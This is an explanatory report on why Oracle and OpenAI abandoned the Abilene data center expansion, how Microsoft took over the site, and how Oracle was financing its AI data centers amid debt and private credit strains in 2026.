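The remaining parts of the chip argument are practical concerns about rack power, cluster size and delivery dates. Newer racks tend to draw more power and give off more heat, so a hall designed for Blackwell may need heavier cabling and more cooling to take later systems. Refitting a finished building can be expensive, but engineers can allow for these needs when designing a new one, so rack power was not much of a reason to give up the expansion.

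Cluster size is a more persuasive explanation. To train a large model, a company links many thousands of chips so that they work as one machine. This is easiest when the chips match, since faster chips otherwise sit idle while slower ones finish. The expansion would have put 600 to 800 MW of new chips beside a larger campus of older ones. Epoch AI counted seven American Stargate sites in April 2026, with over 9 GW planned in total. Without Abilene's 1.2 GW, the other six average about 1.3 GW each, so OpenAI could hope to put about twice as many matching chips together at a typical site elsewhere. Cluster size matters much less for inference, which a company can spread over many smaller groups of chips. Inference accounted for 3 GW of the 5 GW in OpenAI's February announcement.

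The delivery date supports the argument only if OpenAI could get replacement capacity sooner. Oracle planned to deliver the first building in Shackelford County in the second half of 2026, well ahead of the Abilene expansion, but OpenAI was already counting on that building. Funderburk expected the first building at Port Washington to open in 2027, about the same time as the expansion. Any extra capacity at these campuses would probably come after the buildings Oracle had already planned, and the last two at Shackelford County are due to be completed in spring 2028. OpenAI might have been able to rent Rubin chips sooner from another cloud company, but then Oracle would not have supplied the replacement.

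The newer chips explain OpenAI's decision less well than Tom's Hardware suggested, because OpenAI could have had Vera Rubin at Abilene too. A preference for larger blocks of matching chips makes more sense, especially if OpenAI wanted the space for training. The year's wait also meant that Abilene had no great speed advantage to make up for its smaller size.

### Where OpenAI put the capacity

Katti, the OpenAI executive, referred only to "other locations", and Reuters' source did not name the campus that would supply the 600 MW. Oracle's statement of 8 March suggests that Oracle had found enough space for OpenAI elsewhere, if it had finished leasing all of the additional 4.5 GW and had no lease on the Abilene expansion. In that case, OpenAI could decline the expansion without giving up any of the computing power it had ordered. This would also explain why Oracle needed a different customer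 for the site.

The most likely replacement is Related Digital's campus near Detroit. It was not among the five sites announced in September 2025, but in March Bloomberg listed it among the projects Oracle and OpenAI had announced under the 4.5 GW agreement. Oracle may therefore have added it after proposing the Abilene expansion. Port Washington is another candidate, since Katti promoted it on the day of the Bloomberg story and Funderburk's firm lists up to ten buildings there after the first. Oracle may also have spread the 600 MW over several campuses.

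OpenAI was also using more suppliers. According to The Deep Dive, it was renting from Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses and expected its first gigawatt of Vera Rubin capacity in the second half of 2026. In August it leased a campus planned at more than 16 times the size of the dropped expansion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI left Abilene because it had stopped looking for large sites, though a lease signed in August cannot prove what OpenAI wanted in February.

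### The cooling outage

The days-long winter outage at Abilene was serious because the operator has to shut the computers down if the cooling stops. Nvidia's GB200 racks produce too much heat for ordinary air cooling, so pipes carry liquid past the chips and then to chillers outside.

Bloomberg did not identify the affected buildings, but Epoch AI counts only two as fully operational at any time that winter. If those were the two affected, the weather disabled the whole working campus, with 206 MW of computing power, or about a tenth of all the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

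It is much less clear that the outage had anything to do with the expansion. Bloomberg gave it as a reason for strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe, separately from its account of why the talks failed. Tom's Hardware wrote that the companies dropped the plan after financing talks failed and winter weather disrupted the cooling, which readers could easily take to mean that the weather was a cause.

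The outage probably did not put Oracle off working with Crusoe, because Oracle kept trying to lease more buildings from it. The exact date of the outage is unknown, so it may have come after OpenAI's refusal, but it probably came before Oracle's final decision. Engineers can also protect new cooling equipment against cold. OpenAI may have had a better reason to worry, since a 2 GW campus would leave more of its computing exposed to the same storm. Spreading the capacity over several states would reduce that risk, but Katti did not give this as a reason.

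### Financing and Oracle's decision

Financing is a more likely reason for Oracle to drop the expansion. Bloomberg's sources said financing "complicated" the negotiations, but they didn't explain who had trouble raising money or which terms were in dispute.

The expansion would have been expensive. At the first campus's cost per megawatt, 800 MW of buildings would have cost about $10 billion and the chips to fill them about $27 billion. Epoch AI estimates a lower total of $25.5 billion for Microsoft's two buildings, including the chips. If the companies had split the costs as they did at the first campus, Oracle would have had to pay for the chips at a time when investors were already uneasy about its debt.

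OpenAI, which pays as it goes, had much less to finance. But its refusal probably made Oracle's position harder. Oracle would have needed a new customer before it could safely sign a lease of about 15 years, and lenders would have wanted to know who that customer was. If the customer hesitated or wanted a shorter contract than OpenAI's, Oracle would have had to carry more of the risk itself.

This is an inference, and the order of events casts doubt on it. Oracle kept pursuing the expansion for some weeks after OpenAI declined, so its managers must have thought they could pay for it. They may have changed their minds about the cost, or the other customer may have backed out. Oracle has not explained its decision publicly. Whatever the obstacle was, it did not make the site unusable for everyone, because Crusoe (2026) announced Microsoft as the new customer three weeks after Bloomberg's story.

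## Who took the land and power that they gave up?

Microsoft took the site. On 27 March 2026, three weeks after Bloomberg's story, Crusoe announced that it would build two data center buildings and a 900 MW power plant for Microsoft next to the first Abilene campus. Before that, Nvidia had paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and tried to bring in Meta as the tenant. Crusoe had begun to clear the land when Oracle and OpenAI gave it up, but the site had no working power supply yet.

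### Nvidia's deposit

Nvidia became involved when Crusoe was looking for a new tenant, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources in a story reprinted by Insurance Journal. They said Nvidia wanted the new buildings to hold its own chips rather than those of its rival AMD. Nvidia paid the deposit and helped arrange Crusoe's talks with Meta. Bloomberg did not report what Nvidia got in return or whether Crusoe would have to refund the money.

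AMD was competing for Crusoe's business. The day before Bloomberg's story, The Information reported that AMD would guarantee a loan of up to $300 million so that Crusoe could buy AMD chips for a data center in Ohio. *AMD Mirrors Nvidia Strategy With $300M Crusoe Backstop Deal* (Suresh, 2026) says the guarantee would help Crusoe borrow at about 6%, and that AMD would lease the chips back if Crusoe could not find enough customers for them. Nvidia had bought shares in Crusoe's 2024 and 2025 funding rounds.

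Meta was an odd choice of tenant for Nvidia, which was trying to keep AMD out. In February, Meta had agreed to deploy 6 GW of AMD equipment, and it would need buildings to house that equipment. Nvidia may have expected the deposit to give it a say over the chips at Abilene. Or it may have thought Meta was likely to take the site anyway and wanted to be part of the discussion.

### Why would a chip supplier pay to hold a building?

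A customer has little use for AI chips without a building that can power and cool them. The Next Web's *Nvidia has bought into a third land and power company this month* describes this as a limit on Nvidia's chip sales that tightens with each generation. Nvidia offers its Rubin chips only with liquid cooling, and it expects rack power to rise from about 250 kW to 600 kW starting in 2027. Older buildings often can't support such equipment. A supplier that gets involved before construction can try to make sure the building suits its products.

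The deposit was also small compared with the possible sale. Epoch AI's $25.5 billion estimate for the two buildings includes the chips. Chips made up nearly three-quarters of the cost at the first campus, and the same share here would be about $18.5 billion. If Nvidia received only half of that, with the rest going to server makers and other suppliers, its gross profit would be nearly $7 billion, based on the gross margin of about 75% that The Next Web reports. So the deposit would be worth paying if it raised Nvidia's chance of making the sale by a little over two percentage points, even if Nvidia never got the money back.

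This calculation assumes that Nvidia could not sell the same chips to someone else. If it could, losing Abilene to AMD would have cost it little, at least in the short run. The deposit makes most sense if buildings with power were scarcer than chips, or if Nvidia wanted to stop AMD from gaining ground with a large customer.

A less flattering interpretation is that Nvidia was propping up demand for its own products. Sellers sometimes finance customers to keep them buying, which makes demand look stronger than it is and leaves the seller with losses if the customers fail. Nvidia had invested in Crusoe and CoreWeave, and in February it had agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI. On this view, the expansion had lost its customers, and Nvidia was paying to keep the project going until another customer signed on.

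Nvidia's $150 million deposit was too small to do much to support demand for its own chips. Suresh reported that Crusoe was expected to spend $4 billion a year over the next decade, so the deposit would cover about two weeks of that spending. Meta was planning capital expenditure of up to $135 billion in 2026 and hardly needed Nvidia's help to afford a data center. AMD's Ohio deal is a much better example of a seller supporting its own demand, because AMD would have to rent its own chips if other customers didn't want them.

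The concern applies more to Nvidia's later deals. By late August, Nvidia had invested in three companies that provide land and power for data centers, by The Information's count. It had also announced a $500 billion plan with six asset managers to finance AI infrastructure. Through one of the three companies, SB Energy, Nvidia secured land, power and building space at an Ohio campus that will hold only Nvidia's systems. If demand for AI computing falls, Nvidia could lose far more on these commitments than it risked at Abilene.

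Another of the three was Lancium, which owns the land at Abilene. The Information reported, without giving an exact figure, that Nvidia invested billions of dollars in Lancium, and that OpenAI had earlier explored investing in the company or buying it. OpenAI had turned down more space at Abilene but was evidently still interested in land and power.

### Meta goes elsewhere

Meta was still in talks with Crusoe when Bloomberg published its story on 6 March, but the talks did not lead to an announced lease at Abilene. It is unclear whether Meta lost interest or Microsoft made a better offer.

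Meta did become a Crusoe customer elsewhere. In June it signed deals for about 1.6 GW at Childress, Texas, and Warrenton, Missouri, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in Stan (2026), *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*. These deals and Microsoft's 900 MW gave Crusoe about 2.5 GW of new business in less than four months, about three times what it lost when Oracle and OpenAI withdrew. However, Crusoe later announced that Google had acquired its site in Wyoming.

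### Microsoft's campus

By 24 March there were reports that Microsoft would lease 700 MW from Crusoe (Shih, 2026, *OpenAI, Oracle Cloud stop expanding further on Stargate data centre in Abilene*). That figure was probably rounded from the critical IT load of the two buildings, which Crusoe announced three days later as 336 MW each, or 672 MW together.

Each of Oracle's eight buildings at the first campus has about 103 MW for its computers. Each of Microsoft's two will have more than three times as much, and together they will have 82% as much as Oracle's eight.

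| | Dropped expansion | Microsoft's campus |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | never signed | announced 27 March 2026 |
| Owner of the chips | Oracle | Microsoft |
| User | OpenAI | probably Microsoft |
| Power for computers | 600 MW, if the announced figure means IT load | 672 MW |
| Total power | about 800 MW | 900 MW |
| Whole Abilene site | about 2.0 GW | 2.1 GW |
| First power | about a year after March 2026 | mid-2027 |

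If the 600 MW in the original plan meant power for computers and the 800 MW meant total power, Microsoft is taking about an eighth more than Oracle and OpenAI planned, by either measure. If 600 MW was the total, Microsoft's campus is 50% larger than the one they first announced.

The 2.1 GW figure for the whole site adds the first campus's 1.2 GW to the 900 MW that Microsoft's power plant can generate, but Microsoft's buildings may use more or less than that. At Epoch AI's usual ratio of total to computing power, 1.3, the buildings would need about 870 MW, leaving the plant little spare capacity. At the first campus's ratio of nearly 1.5, they would need about 980 MW, more than the plant can produce. Crusoe plans to install batteries, which can cover short interruptions, and Microsoft may also need a grid connection for longer ones.

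*Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the new plant will be far larger than the 350 MW gas plant at the first campus. The older plant is meant as a backup, while Microsoft's plant will supply its buildings directly, so Crusoe may have avoided waiting for another large grid connection.

Microsoft had an advantage over Oracle as a tenant because it did not need OpenAI or anyone else to sign a contract first. Epoch AI expects Microsoft to own the chips and probably use them itself. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and was once its only cloud provider. O'Brien sees Microsoft's takeover of the expansion as a sign of how far the two companies have drifted apart, since they will now run separate projects side by side.

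### Is it the same site?

Microsoft is building on the land where Oracle and OpenAI planned to expand. Crusoe's announcement obscures this by describing a "new, dedicated" campus "adjacent" to the existing one, without mentioning Oracle or OpenAI. Like the dropped expansion, Microsoft's campus is adjacent to Oracle's first eight buildings.

Epoch AI reports that Microsoft's campus is on the site planned for the expansion, and O'Brien reports that Microsoft took over the project OpenAI had declined. Baxtel's *OpenAI*, an entry in a data center directory, also says that Microsoft leased "the two expansion buildings". The dates support these accounts, because Crusoe began clearing the land in November 2025, while it was still negotiating with Oracle and OpenAI.

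Epoch AI also writes that Microsoft "acquired" the site, but Baxtel and Shih both describe a lease. A lease is more likely because Lancium owns the land and Crusoe develops buildings for tenants. Crusoe's announcement did not give the rent or the length of the agreement.

Crusoe may have replaced six planned buildings with two larger ones, although it could have done so before Microsoft became involved. The Decoder had described Oracle's proposal as six more buildings, while Microsoft is getting two. Six buildings like those at the first campus would have 618 MW for their computers, close to the 600 MW that Oracle and OpenAI announced.

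It is less clear whether Microsoft also took over the power planned for Oracle's expansion. Microsoft's 900 MW will come from a plant that Crusoe has not finished. Oracle's expansion would also have needed a new supply, because the existing substations had no power to spare, but the companies never announced what that supply would be. If they had planned to use the same plant, Microsoft took over that plan along with the land. Microsoft did not take any electricity away from OpenAI's existing computers.

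### Progress at the two campuses

Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at the first campus by 10 September 2026. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors that the six buildings accounted for 618 MW and 75% of the campus's capacity, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean that the chips are installed and ready for OpenAI to use.

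Oracle's chip deliveries fit this count. Magouyrk said that Oracle delivered 131,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) to Abilene from June to August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. The six-month total of about 200,000 is enough to fill four buildings at 50,000 each, which matches the increase from two buildings running in early March to six delivered by September.

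The second phase began slowly. According to the same figures, only about 69,000 GPUs arrived between March and May, enough for one building and part of another. Epoch AI estimates that the third and fourth buildings were both running by 23 May, but that date is probably a little early.

The status of the last two buildings is less certain. Epoch AI lists them as operational from an estimated date of 1 November, and its latest satellite image of the campus is from July. It based the estimate on the third building, which looked about as finished the previous September as the eighth did in March. It expected the third building to take seven more months, and applied the same interval to the eighth.

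Epoch AI has since moved its date for the third building to late May, which makes the interval about eight months. The same method would now have the eighth building opening in the second half of November, which fits better with Oracle's description that month, "nearly complete." The evidence therefore best supports a count of six buildings running in early December, with the other two finished or close to it. If those two open by the end of the year, Crusoe will have met the schedule it gave in March.

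Magouyrk said in September that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra at the Abilene campus. The campus was therefore large enough to train a leading model, even if OpenAI wanted larger groups of matching chips for training.

Microsoft's campus has no computers running yet, and public evidence is too limited to tell whether it is on schedule. Epoch AI still listed the campus as under construction in July, but its latest detailed satellite image, which showed workers still clearing the land, was from 16 January, more than two months before Crusoe announced the deal.

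Crusoe's mid-2027 date is for getting electricity to the first building, and Microsoft will still need time after that to install and test the chips. Epoch AI's opening dates of September and November 2027 are the filed completion dates. If Epoch AI added six months, as it does for Shackelford County, Microsoft's buildings would open in March and May 2028.

On the first campus, the second building seems to have opened around its filed completion date in December 2025, but the fourth was due by late March 2026 and was not yet fully operational then. Microsoft's buildings also depend on a new power plant, another large project that Crusoe has to finish on time. Microsoft withdrew from some other data center deals later in 2026, but in November Baxtel still listed it as having leased the Abilene expansion.

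## How was Oracle paying for its data centers in March 2026?

Oracle was paying for its data centers largely with borrowed money. In the year to the end of February 2026, its business brought in $23.5 billion in cash, while it spent $48.3 billion on capital expenditure, as Oracle (2026) reported on 10 March. It covered the difference mainly by selling bonds.

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were also borrowing for AI. *Oracle's collapsing stock shows the AI boom is running into two hard limits* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that all four had higher credit ratings and stronger cash positions than Oracle, and that their businesses could generate far more cash than they spent. Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global Visible Alpha, called the hyperscalers' finances "very good with the exception of Oracle" in *Oracle blows investors away with 22% 'hyper growth'* (Gerut, 2026).

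Oracle was also building mainly for one customer, OpenAI, which needed repeated funding rounds to pay its bills. Oracle's lenders, unlike Microsoft's, were therefore relying on OpenAI as well as on the company they lent to. This gave credit investors reason to pay attention when Bloomberg reported that financing had complicated the Abilene talks.

### The funding gap

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's ordinary business brings in after it has paid its staff, suppliers, interest and taxes. Subtracting capital expenditure gives free cash flow. If free cash flow is negative, the company has to cover the shortfall from savings, by borrowing or by selling shares.

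Oracle publishes this subtraction every quarter for the previous 12 months (in billions of dollars, rounded):

| Year to the end of | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 19.1 | 7.9 | 11.3 |
| February 2025 | 20.7 | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| May 2025 | 20.8 | 21.2 | −0.4 |
| August 2025 | 21.5 | 27.4 | −5.9 |
| November 2025 | 22.3 | 35.5 | −13.2 |
| February 2026 | 23.5 | 48.3 | −24.7 |

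Oracle's operating cash flow grew 13% in the last year of the table, but its capital expenditure more than tripled.

Oracle was spending faster at the end of the 12-month period than over the period as a whole. From December to February, its operating cash flow was $7.2 billion and its capital expenditure was $18.6 billion, a gap of $11.5 billion.

Oracle planned to spend about $50 billion in the fiscal year ending in May 2026, $15 billion more than it had forecast before December. If operating cash flow stayed at $23.5 billion, spending would exceed it by $26.5 billion for the full year. Oracle left the $50 billion forecast unchanged on 10 March, but it had already spent $39.2 billion in the first nine months, so keeping to the plan meant cutting its quarterly spending by about 40%.

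Oracle was still profitable, with net income of $16.2 billion over the same 12 months. Profit and cash flow differed so much because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over the years a company uses it. In the nine months when Oracle spent $39.2 billion, its depreciation (the part of equipment costs charged against profit) was only $5.2 billion. Most of the cost of the new data centers would reduce profits in later years.

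### Debt, cash and the February plan

Oracle's borrowings rose from $92.6 billion in May 2025 to $108.1 billion in November and $134.6 billion at the end of February. The February total was nearly six times the company's annual operating cash flow.

Oracle still had much of the new money left. Over those nine months it borrowed about $45 billion more than it repaid and raised another $5 billion from preferred shares. It used about $22 billion to cover the funding gap and paid $4.3 billion in dividends. Its cash rose by nearly $28 billion, to $38.5 billion.

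Oracle was therefore in no danger of running out of cash the week it gave up the Abilene expansion. If it kept using up cash as fast as it did in the latest quarter, dividends included, its $38.5 billion would last about nine months, or less than seven if it also repaid the $9.9 billion of debt due within a year. The chips for the expansion would have cost very roughly $27 billion, and Oracle would probably not have needed most of them until 2027. If Oracle dropped the expansion because of financing, it was more likely worried about paying for the chips later than about running short of cash in March.

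Most of the cash came from a plan that Oracle (2026) announced on 1 February to raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the calendar year, about half from debt and half from shares. The debt would come from a single bond sale, the only one Oracle expected to hold in 2026. Oracle priced $25 billion of bonds on 2 February.

For the half of the money that would come from shares, Oracle first sold $5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and later turns into ordinary shares. It also gained approval to sell up to $20 billion of new ordinary shares gradually at market prices. By 10 March, it had raised $30 billion in all but had not started selling the ordinary shares.

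Oracle therefore had a direct interest in its share price. Raising $20 billion would have taken about 131 million new shares, or 4.5% of the company, at the closing price of $152.96 on the day of Bloomberg's story, but fewer than half as many at the previous September's peak.

The statement about bonds also left Oracle free to borrow in other ways, such as through bank loans, and did not limit how much developers like Crusoe could borrow to construct buildings for Oracle to lease.

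Oracle expected to need more money after 2026. In December, co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk responded to analysts who thought the company would have to raise upwards of $100 billion to complete its data centers, saying it would need "less, if not substantially less", according to Gerut (2026), in *Oracle is under pressure from more than $100 billion in debt*. In March, finance chief Doug Kehring described the $50 billion as this year's part of that total, in remarks reproduced by Platformonomics (2026), a technology newsletter skeptical of Oracle.

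### Rent that had not started

At the end of November 2025, Oracle had committed to $248 billion in future rent on leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity. Oracle's debt does not include this rent, which appears only in the notes to its accounts until the leases begin. Most of the leases were due to start by fiscal 2028 and would run for 15 to 19 years.

Three months earlier the figure had been $100 billion. *Oracle's $248 Billion Rent is Next AI 'Bombshell'* (Bryant, 2025) pointed out that Oracle left the increase out of its December earnings release and investor call and disclosed it only in the full quarterly filing the next day. By the end of February the figure had reached $262 billion, according to *Oracle* (2026) by Calcbench, which collects data from company accounts.

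The $262 billion in rent is a different kind of obligation from the $134.6 billion of debt. Oracle had already received the borrowed money and had to repay it, whereas it would pay the rent over many years for buildings it could use to earn revenue. If the payments are even, the new leases will cost about $14 billion to $17 billion a year once all of them have begun. That is well over half of Oracle's current operating cash flow, so Oracle needs its customers to be paying by then.

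Oracle's lease commitments rose by $14 billion in the latest quarter, after rising by $148 billion in the quarter before. The slowdown fits Oracle's statement on 8 March that it had finished leasing the 4.5 GW for OpenAI, and suggests that it signed most of those leases in the autumn. The total never included the Abilene expansion.

### What the backlog could prove

Oracle answered questions about its debt by pointing to its remaining performance obligations (RPO), the backlog of signed customer contracts it had not yet delivered and counted as revenue. RPO more than quadrupled in a year to $455 billion in August 2025 (Oracle, 2025). It reached $523 billion in November and $553 billion in February 2026. Analysts had expected $541 billion for February, according to S&P Global (2026).

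Oracle does not break down the total by customer in its results. OpenAI's agreement is worth more than $300 billion, so it probably accounts for at least 54% of the February figure. The same $300 billion would have been about two-thirds of the August figure. The share fell because Oracle signed other customers, and Oracle named Meta and Nvidia among those behind the increase in November.

Dependence on OpenAI also worried investors in other companies. Microsoft's shares dropped 12% after it disclosed that 45% of its future cloud growth was tied to OpenAI, according to *Oracle defused 'the key risk going into 2026,' BofA argues* (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2026). Microsoft could withstand a disappointment more easily than Oracle, though, because it had not borrowed as heavily to serve OpenAI.

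The backlog is good evidence that customers wanted Oracle's computing power enough to sign contracts for it. In November, Oracle expected to turn about 10% of the backlog into revenue within a year, 30% in the two years after that, 35% in the next two and the rest later. That is about $52 billion in the first year and an average of more than $90 billion a year in the fourth and fifth.

Oracle's contracts don't guarantee that its customers will be able to pay. OpenAI would owe Oracle more than $300 billion over five years, an average of over $60 billion a year, which is three times the annualized revenue OpenAI had reached in 2025. OpenAI expected its revenue to grow enough to cover the payments, but it had also made large commitments to other suppliers. If it ran short, Oracle could have to accept less money or wait longer for it, even with a valid contract. When Oracle announced the February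 plan, it listed a customer's "ability to fund its commitments" among the risks.

RPO also counts revenue before costs. Oracle planned to spend about $40 billion on chips for the 1.2 GW Abilene campus. At the same rate, chips for the 4.5 GW agreement would cost $150 billion. If the new leases cost about $15 billion a year and nearly all of them are for OpenAI, five years of rent would add $75 billion. That would leave about $75 billion of the $300 billion for electricity, staff, interest and profit.

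These estimates are crude because chip prices change and some of the leases may be for other customers. They suggest that the agreement could make money if OpenAI paid in full and on time, but that there was not much room for a discount or a long delay. Oracle also has to buy the chips before OpenAI can use them, so even a profitable contract can mean years of negative free cash flow.

Platformonomics calculated that Oracle was spending $3.18 on capital expenditure for each dollar of cloud infrastructure revenue, compared with $0.75 at Amazon's cloud business. At roughly $3 per dollar, it estimated that Oracle would have to spend $1.5 trillion to fulfill $500 billion of remaining performance obligations (contracted revenue not yet recognized).

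The $3.18 is correct for the nine months to February, but the $1.5 trillion does not follow from it. A fast-growing company buys equipment now that will earn most of its revenue later, so its spending is high relative to its current sales. Based on the Abilene figures, chips cost about 50 cents per dollar of OpenAI's contract. Amazon's ratio is lower partly because its much larger business already earns money from equipment bought in earlier years.

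### Signs of strain

The most closely watched sign was the price of credit default swaps (CDS) on Oracle's debt, which insure investors against a default by the company. At a price of one percentage point, for example, an investor pays $100,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt. The price rises when investors think default is more likely or when more of them want protection.

Lisa Shalett, chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, told Fortune in October 2025 that the prices of Oracle's credit default swaps (CDS) were the first thing on her screen every morning. Roytburg reported that by mid-December, Oracle's "credit-risk gauge" was at its highest since 2009. On 13 March 2026, Platformonomics still described CDS prices as elevated.

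The price of Oracle's CDS reflected more than the chance that Oracle would default. Investors who feared an AI bust could also use the swaps to hedge against losses elsewhere, because Oracle was the most indebted of the large companies involved. Such demand raises the price even if nothing has changed at Oracle. Shalett treated the price partly as a measure of the market's mood, calling it "an early indication to us that people are getting nervous".

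Some of Oracle's newer bonds were also trading at junk-like yields in December, meaning that investors were demanding more interest than is usual for bonds with Oracle's rating. Junk bonds are bonds that rating agencies consider speculative, and many cautious funds avoid them or are not allowed to hold them. Oracle's bonds were still rated investment grade, although Roytburg's description of them as "once investment grade" could suggest otherwise.

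The rating agencies were less worried than bond investors. Moody's rated Oracle Baa2, two notches above junk. According to CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits*, Moody's and S&P had negative outlooks on the company in mid-December, meaning they saw a downgrade as more likely than an upgrade, while Fitch rated it BBB with a stable outlook. A downgrade would have raised Oracle's borrowing costs for the rest of its data centers.

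Some of the strain was among the companies that finance Oracle's landlords. On 17 December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl, a part-owner of the first Abilene campus, would not fund a roughly $10 billion site that Related Digital was developing for Oracle in Michigan. Oracle said Related Digital had chosen a different investor. The Michigan project, which is the most likely replacement for the Abilene expansion, continued without Blue Owl, but Oracle could not count on the same investor for every new campus.

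Banks were also trying to sell construction loans tied to Oracle's leases. Banks normally sell parts of such large loans to limit how much money they have at risk with one company. If they can't find buyers, they have less room to lend for the next Oracle site, even if Oracle has never missed a payment.

In January 2026, bondholders sued Oracle over the $18 billion of bonds it had sold in September 2025. They alleged that Oracle had failed to tell buyers how much more debt its AI plans would soon require. Oracle's latest published figure for future leases was $100 billion when they bought the bonds, and it had risen to $248 billion by the end of November. The bondholders would have to show that Oracle hid something at the time of the sale, and the later increase does not prove that it did.

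In the first week of March, Bloomberg reported that Oracle was planning thousands of job cuts. The investment bank TD Cowen had estimated as many as 30,000, according to CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth*. Oracle had about 162,000 employees in May 2025. On 11 March, the day after it reported its results, Oracle raised its restructuring budget from $1.6 billion to $2.1 billion. Most of that was for severance pay.

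The job cuts could close only part of the funding gap. If each job cost Oracle $200,000 a year, eliminating 30,000 would save $6 billion, about a quarter of the gap. Oracle said it was reorganizing its product teams because AI tools let fewer people write more software, which doesn't rule out the funding gap as another reason. The restructuring plan dated from the first half of the fiscal year, so it was not a response to the events of March.

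### The case for Oracle

Bank of America's analysts thought Oracle's February funding plan had removed a serious danger. Lichtenberg and Roytburg reported that the analysts considered uncertainty about how much the hyperscalers would borrow the biggest risk at the start of the year. Bond investors had feared that the big technology companies would issue so much new debt that the bonds investors already held would fall in price. Oracle promised a single sale, which told investors how much it would issue and when.

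The market's first reaction supported this view. Investors ordered far more of Oracle's bonds than it had to sell. The extra yield on Meta's bonds also fell slightly that Monday, by about 0.03 percentage points, even though Oracle had just sold $25 billion of debt.

Bank of America was mainly addressing the supply of bonds, not whether OpenAI would pay Oracle. The plan did reduce the risk from OpenAI not paying a little, because Oracle does not have to repay money raised from shares. Some analysts praised the plan's balance of shares and debt, according to Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026). Shareholders were less pleased, and the stock closed down 2.5% on 2 February, partly because of doubts about Nvidia's investment in OpenAI.

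There was little sign that Oracle would struggle to pay its existing lenders. In the latest quarter, its operating income of $5.5 billion was more than four times its interest bill of $1.2 billion. Otto put Oracle's debt at three to four times shareholders' equity, which she called "pretty significant leverage". But that ratio had fallen from 4.4 in May 2025, as profits and the new preferred shares nearly doubled the company's equity.

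On 10 March, Oracle reported that quarterly revenue had risen 22% from a year earlier to $17.2 billion, and cloud infrastructure revenue had risen 84% to $4.9 billion. Adjusted earnings were $1.79 a share, above the $1.71 that analysts expected. Oracle also raised its revenue forecast for the next fiscal year to $90 billion, about a third more than the $67 billion it expected for the current one.

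Magouyrk said Oracle had delivered more than 400 MW of capacity to customers during the quarter, 90% of it on or ahead of schedule. On-time delivery also mattered to lenders, because Oracle cannot start charging for a data center until the customer can use it.

Oracle's stock rose nearly 10% after hours on the same evening that the company reported its largest funding gap yet. The rise recovered less than half of the stock's loss of about 20% for the year. Shareholders may accept the gap in exchange for faster growth, but bondholders receive the same interest however fast Oracle grows, and mainly care about being repaid.

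More importantly for bondholders, Oracle said it did not expect to raise any more money for the large AI contracts that made up most of the $29 billion increase in its backlog. Customers with these contracts either pay in advance so that Oracle can buy the chips, or buy the chips themselves and supply them to Oracle. Kehring called this "the uncoupling of CapEx with capital requirements from Oracle".

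A customer that buys its own chips takes on much of the risk. If that customer runs into trouble, Oracle may be left with an empty building, but not with billions of dollars of hardware bought with borrowed money.

So far it applied to only a small part of the business. The whole $29 billion increase was about 5% of the backlog, and Oracle did not say that it had changed the terms of its much larger agreement with OpenAI. The accounts also show little sign that prepayments had begun to arrive. Oracle records customers' advance payments as deferred revenue, and the current portion of that balance was $9.9 billion at the end of February, the same as in November.

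## How did private credit and the Iran war bear on data center finance?

In early 2026, investors were asking for billions of dollars back from private credit funds, which lend some of the money that builds data centers. The Iran war, which began on 28 February, raised oil prices and made interest rate cuts look less likely. Either development could make a data center more expensive to finance. In its story on Abilene, Bloomberg did not blame either for the failure of the talks. But the story came out a week into the war, on the day BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, limited withdrawals from a $26 billion fund.

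### Why private credit funds limit withdrawals

A private credit fund collects money from investors, usually borrows more, and lends it to companies for several years. Most of these loans rarely trade, so a fund that needs cash has to wait for repayment or find a buyer privately. Bloomberg's *BlackRock $26 Billion Private Credit Fund Limits Withdrawals* (2026) puts the industry at $1.8 trillion.

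Private credit funds traditionally raised money from pension funds and insurers, which can leave it invested for years. More recently, managers have also sold these funds to individuals, often as non-traded business development companies (BDCs). These are American lending funds whose shares are not listed on a stock exchange, so investors who want to leave have to sell their shares back to the fund. A typical fund offers to buy back up to 5% of its shares each quarter. If investors ask to sell more than that, it can buy back the same fraction of each request.

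Without a limit on withdrawals, a fund facing many requests might have to sell loans quickly at low prices, and the investors who stayed would bear the loss. BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, told the BBC that waiving the limit would therefore violate his duty to investors. "Those are the rules — live with it," he said, as quoted in Semafor's *Fine print holds as private credit funds limit withdrawals* (2026).

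A withdrawal limit can also make investors more anxious to leave, because those who expect to wait for their money have a reason to ask for it early. Blackstone, another large asset manager, restricted withdrawals from a property fund in November 2022, and even more investors asked to leave in December, according to Morningstar.

### The withdrawals of February and March 2026

Blue Owl, a part-owner of the first Abilene campus, was the first of the three big managers to cause alarm. In February, it stopped offering quarterly buybacks at its fund Blue Owl Capital Corporation II and promised investors payouts from asset sales and loan repayments instead, according to InvestmentNews' *BlackRock curbs redemptions at HPS private credit fund as investors weigh risks* (2026).

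Investors in Blackstone's flagship private credit fund, the largest of its kind, then asked to redeem 7.9% of its shares, worth about $3.7 billion. Blackstone raised its limit on redemptions to 7% and covered the remaining 0.9% with money from the firm and its employees, so it met every request (Alternative Credit Investor's *Blackstone private credit fund sees surge in redemptions* (2026)). More than 25 senior leaders put in about $150 million, and the firm added $250 million (Bloomberg's *Blackstone Staff Opened Wallets With BCRED Under Pressure* (2026)).

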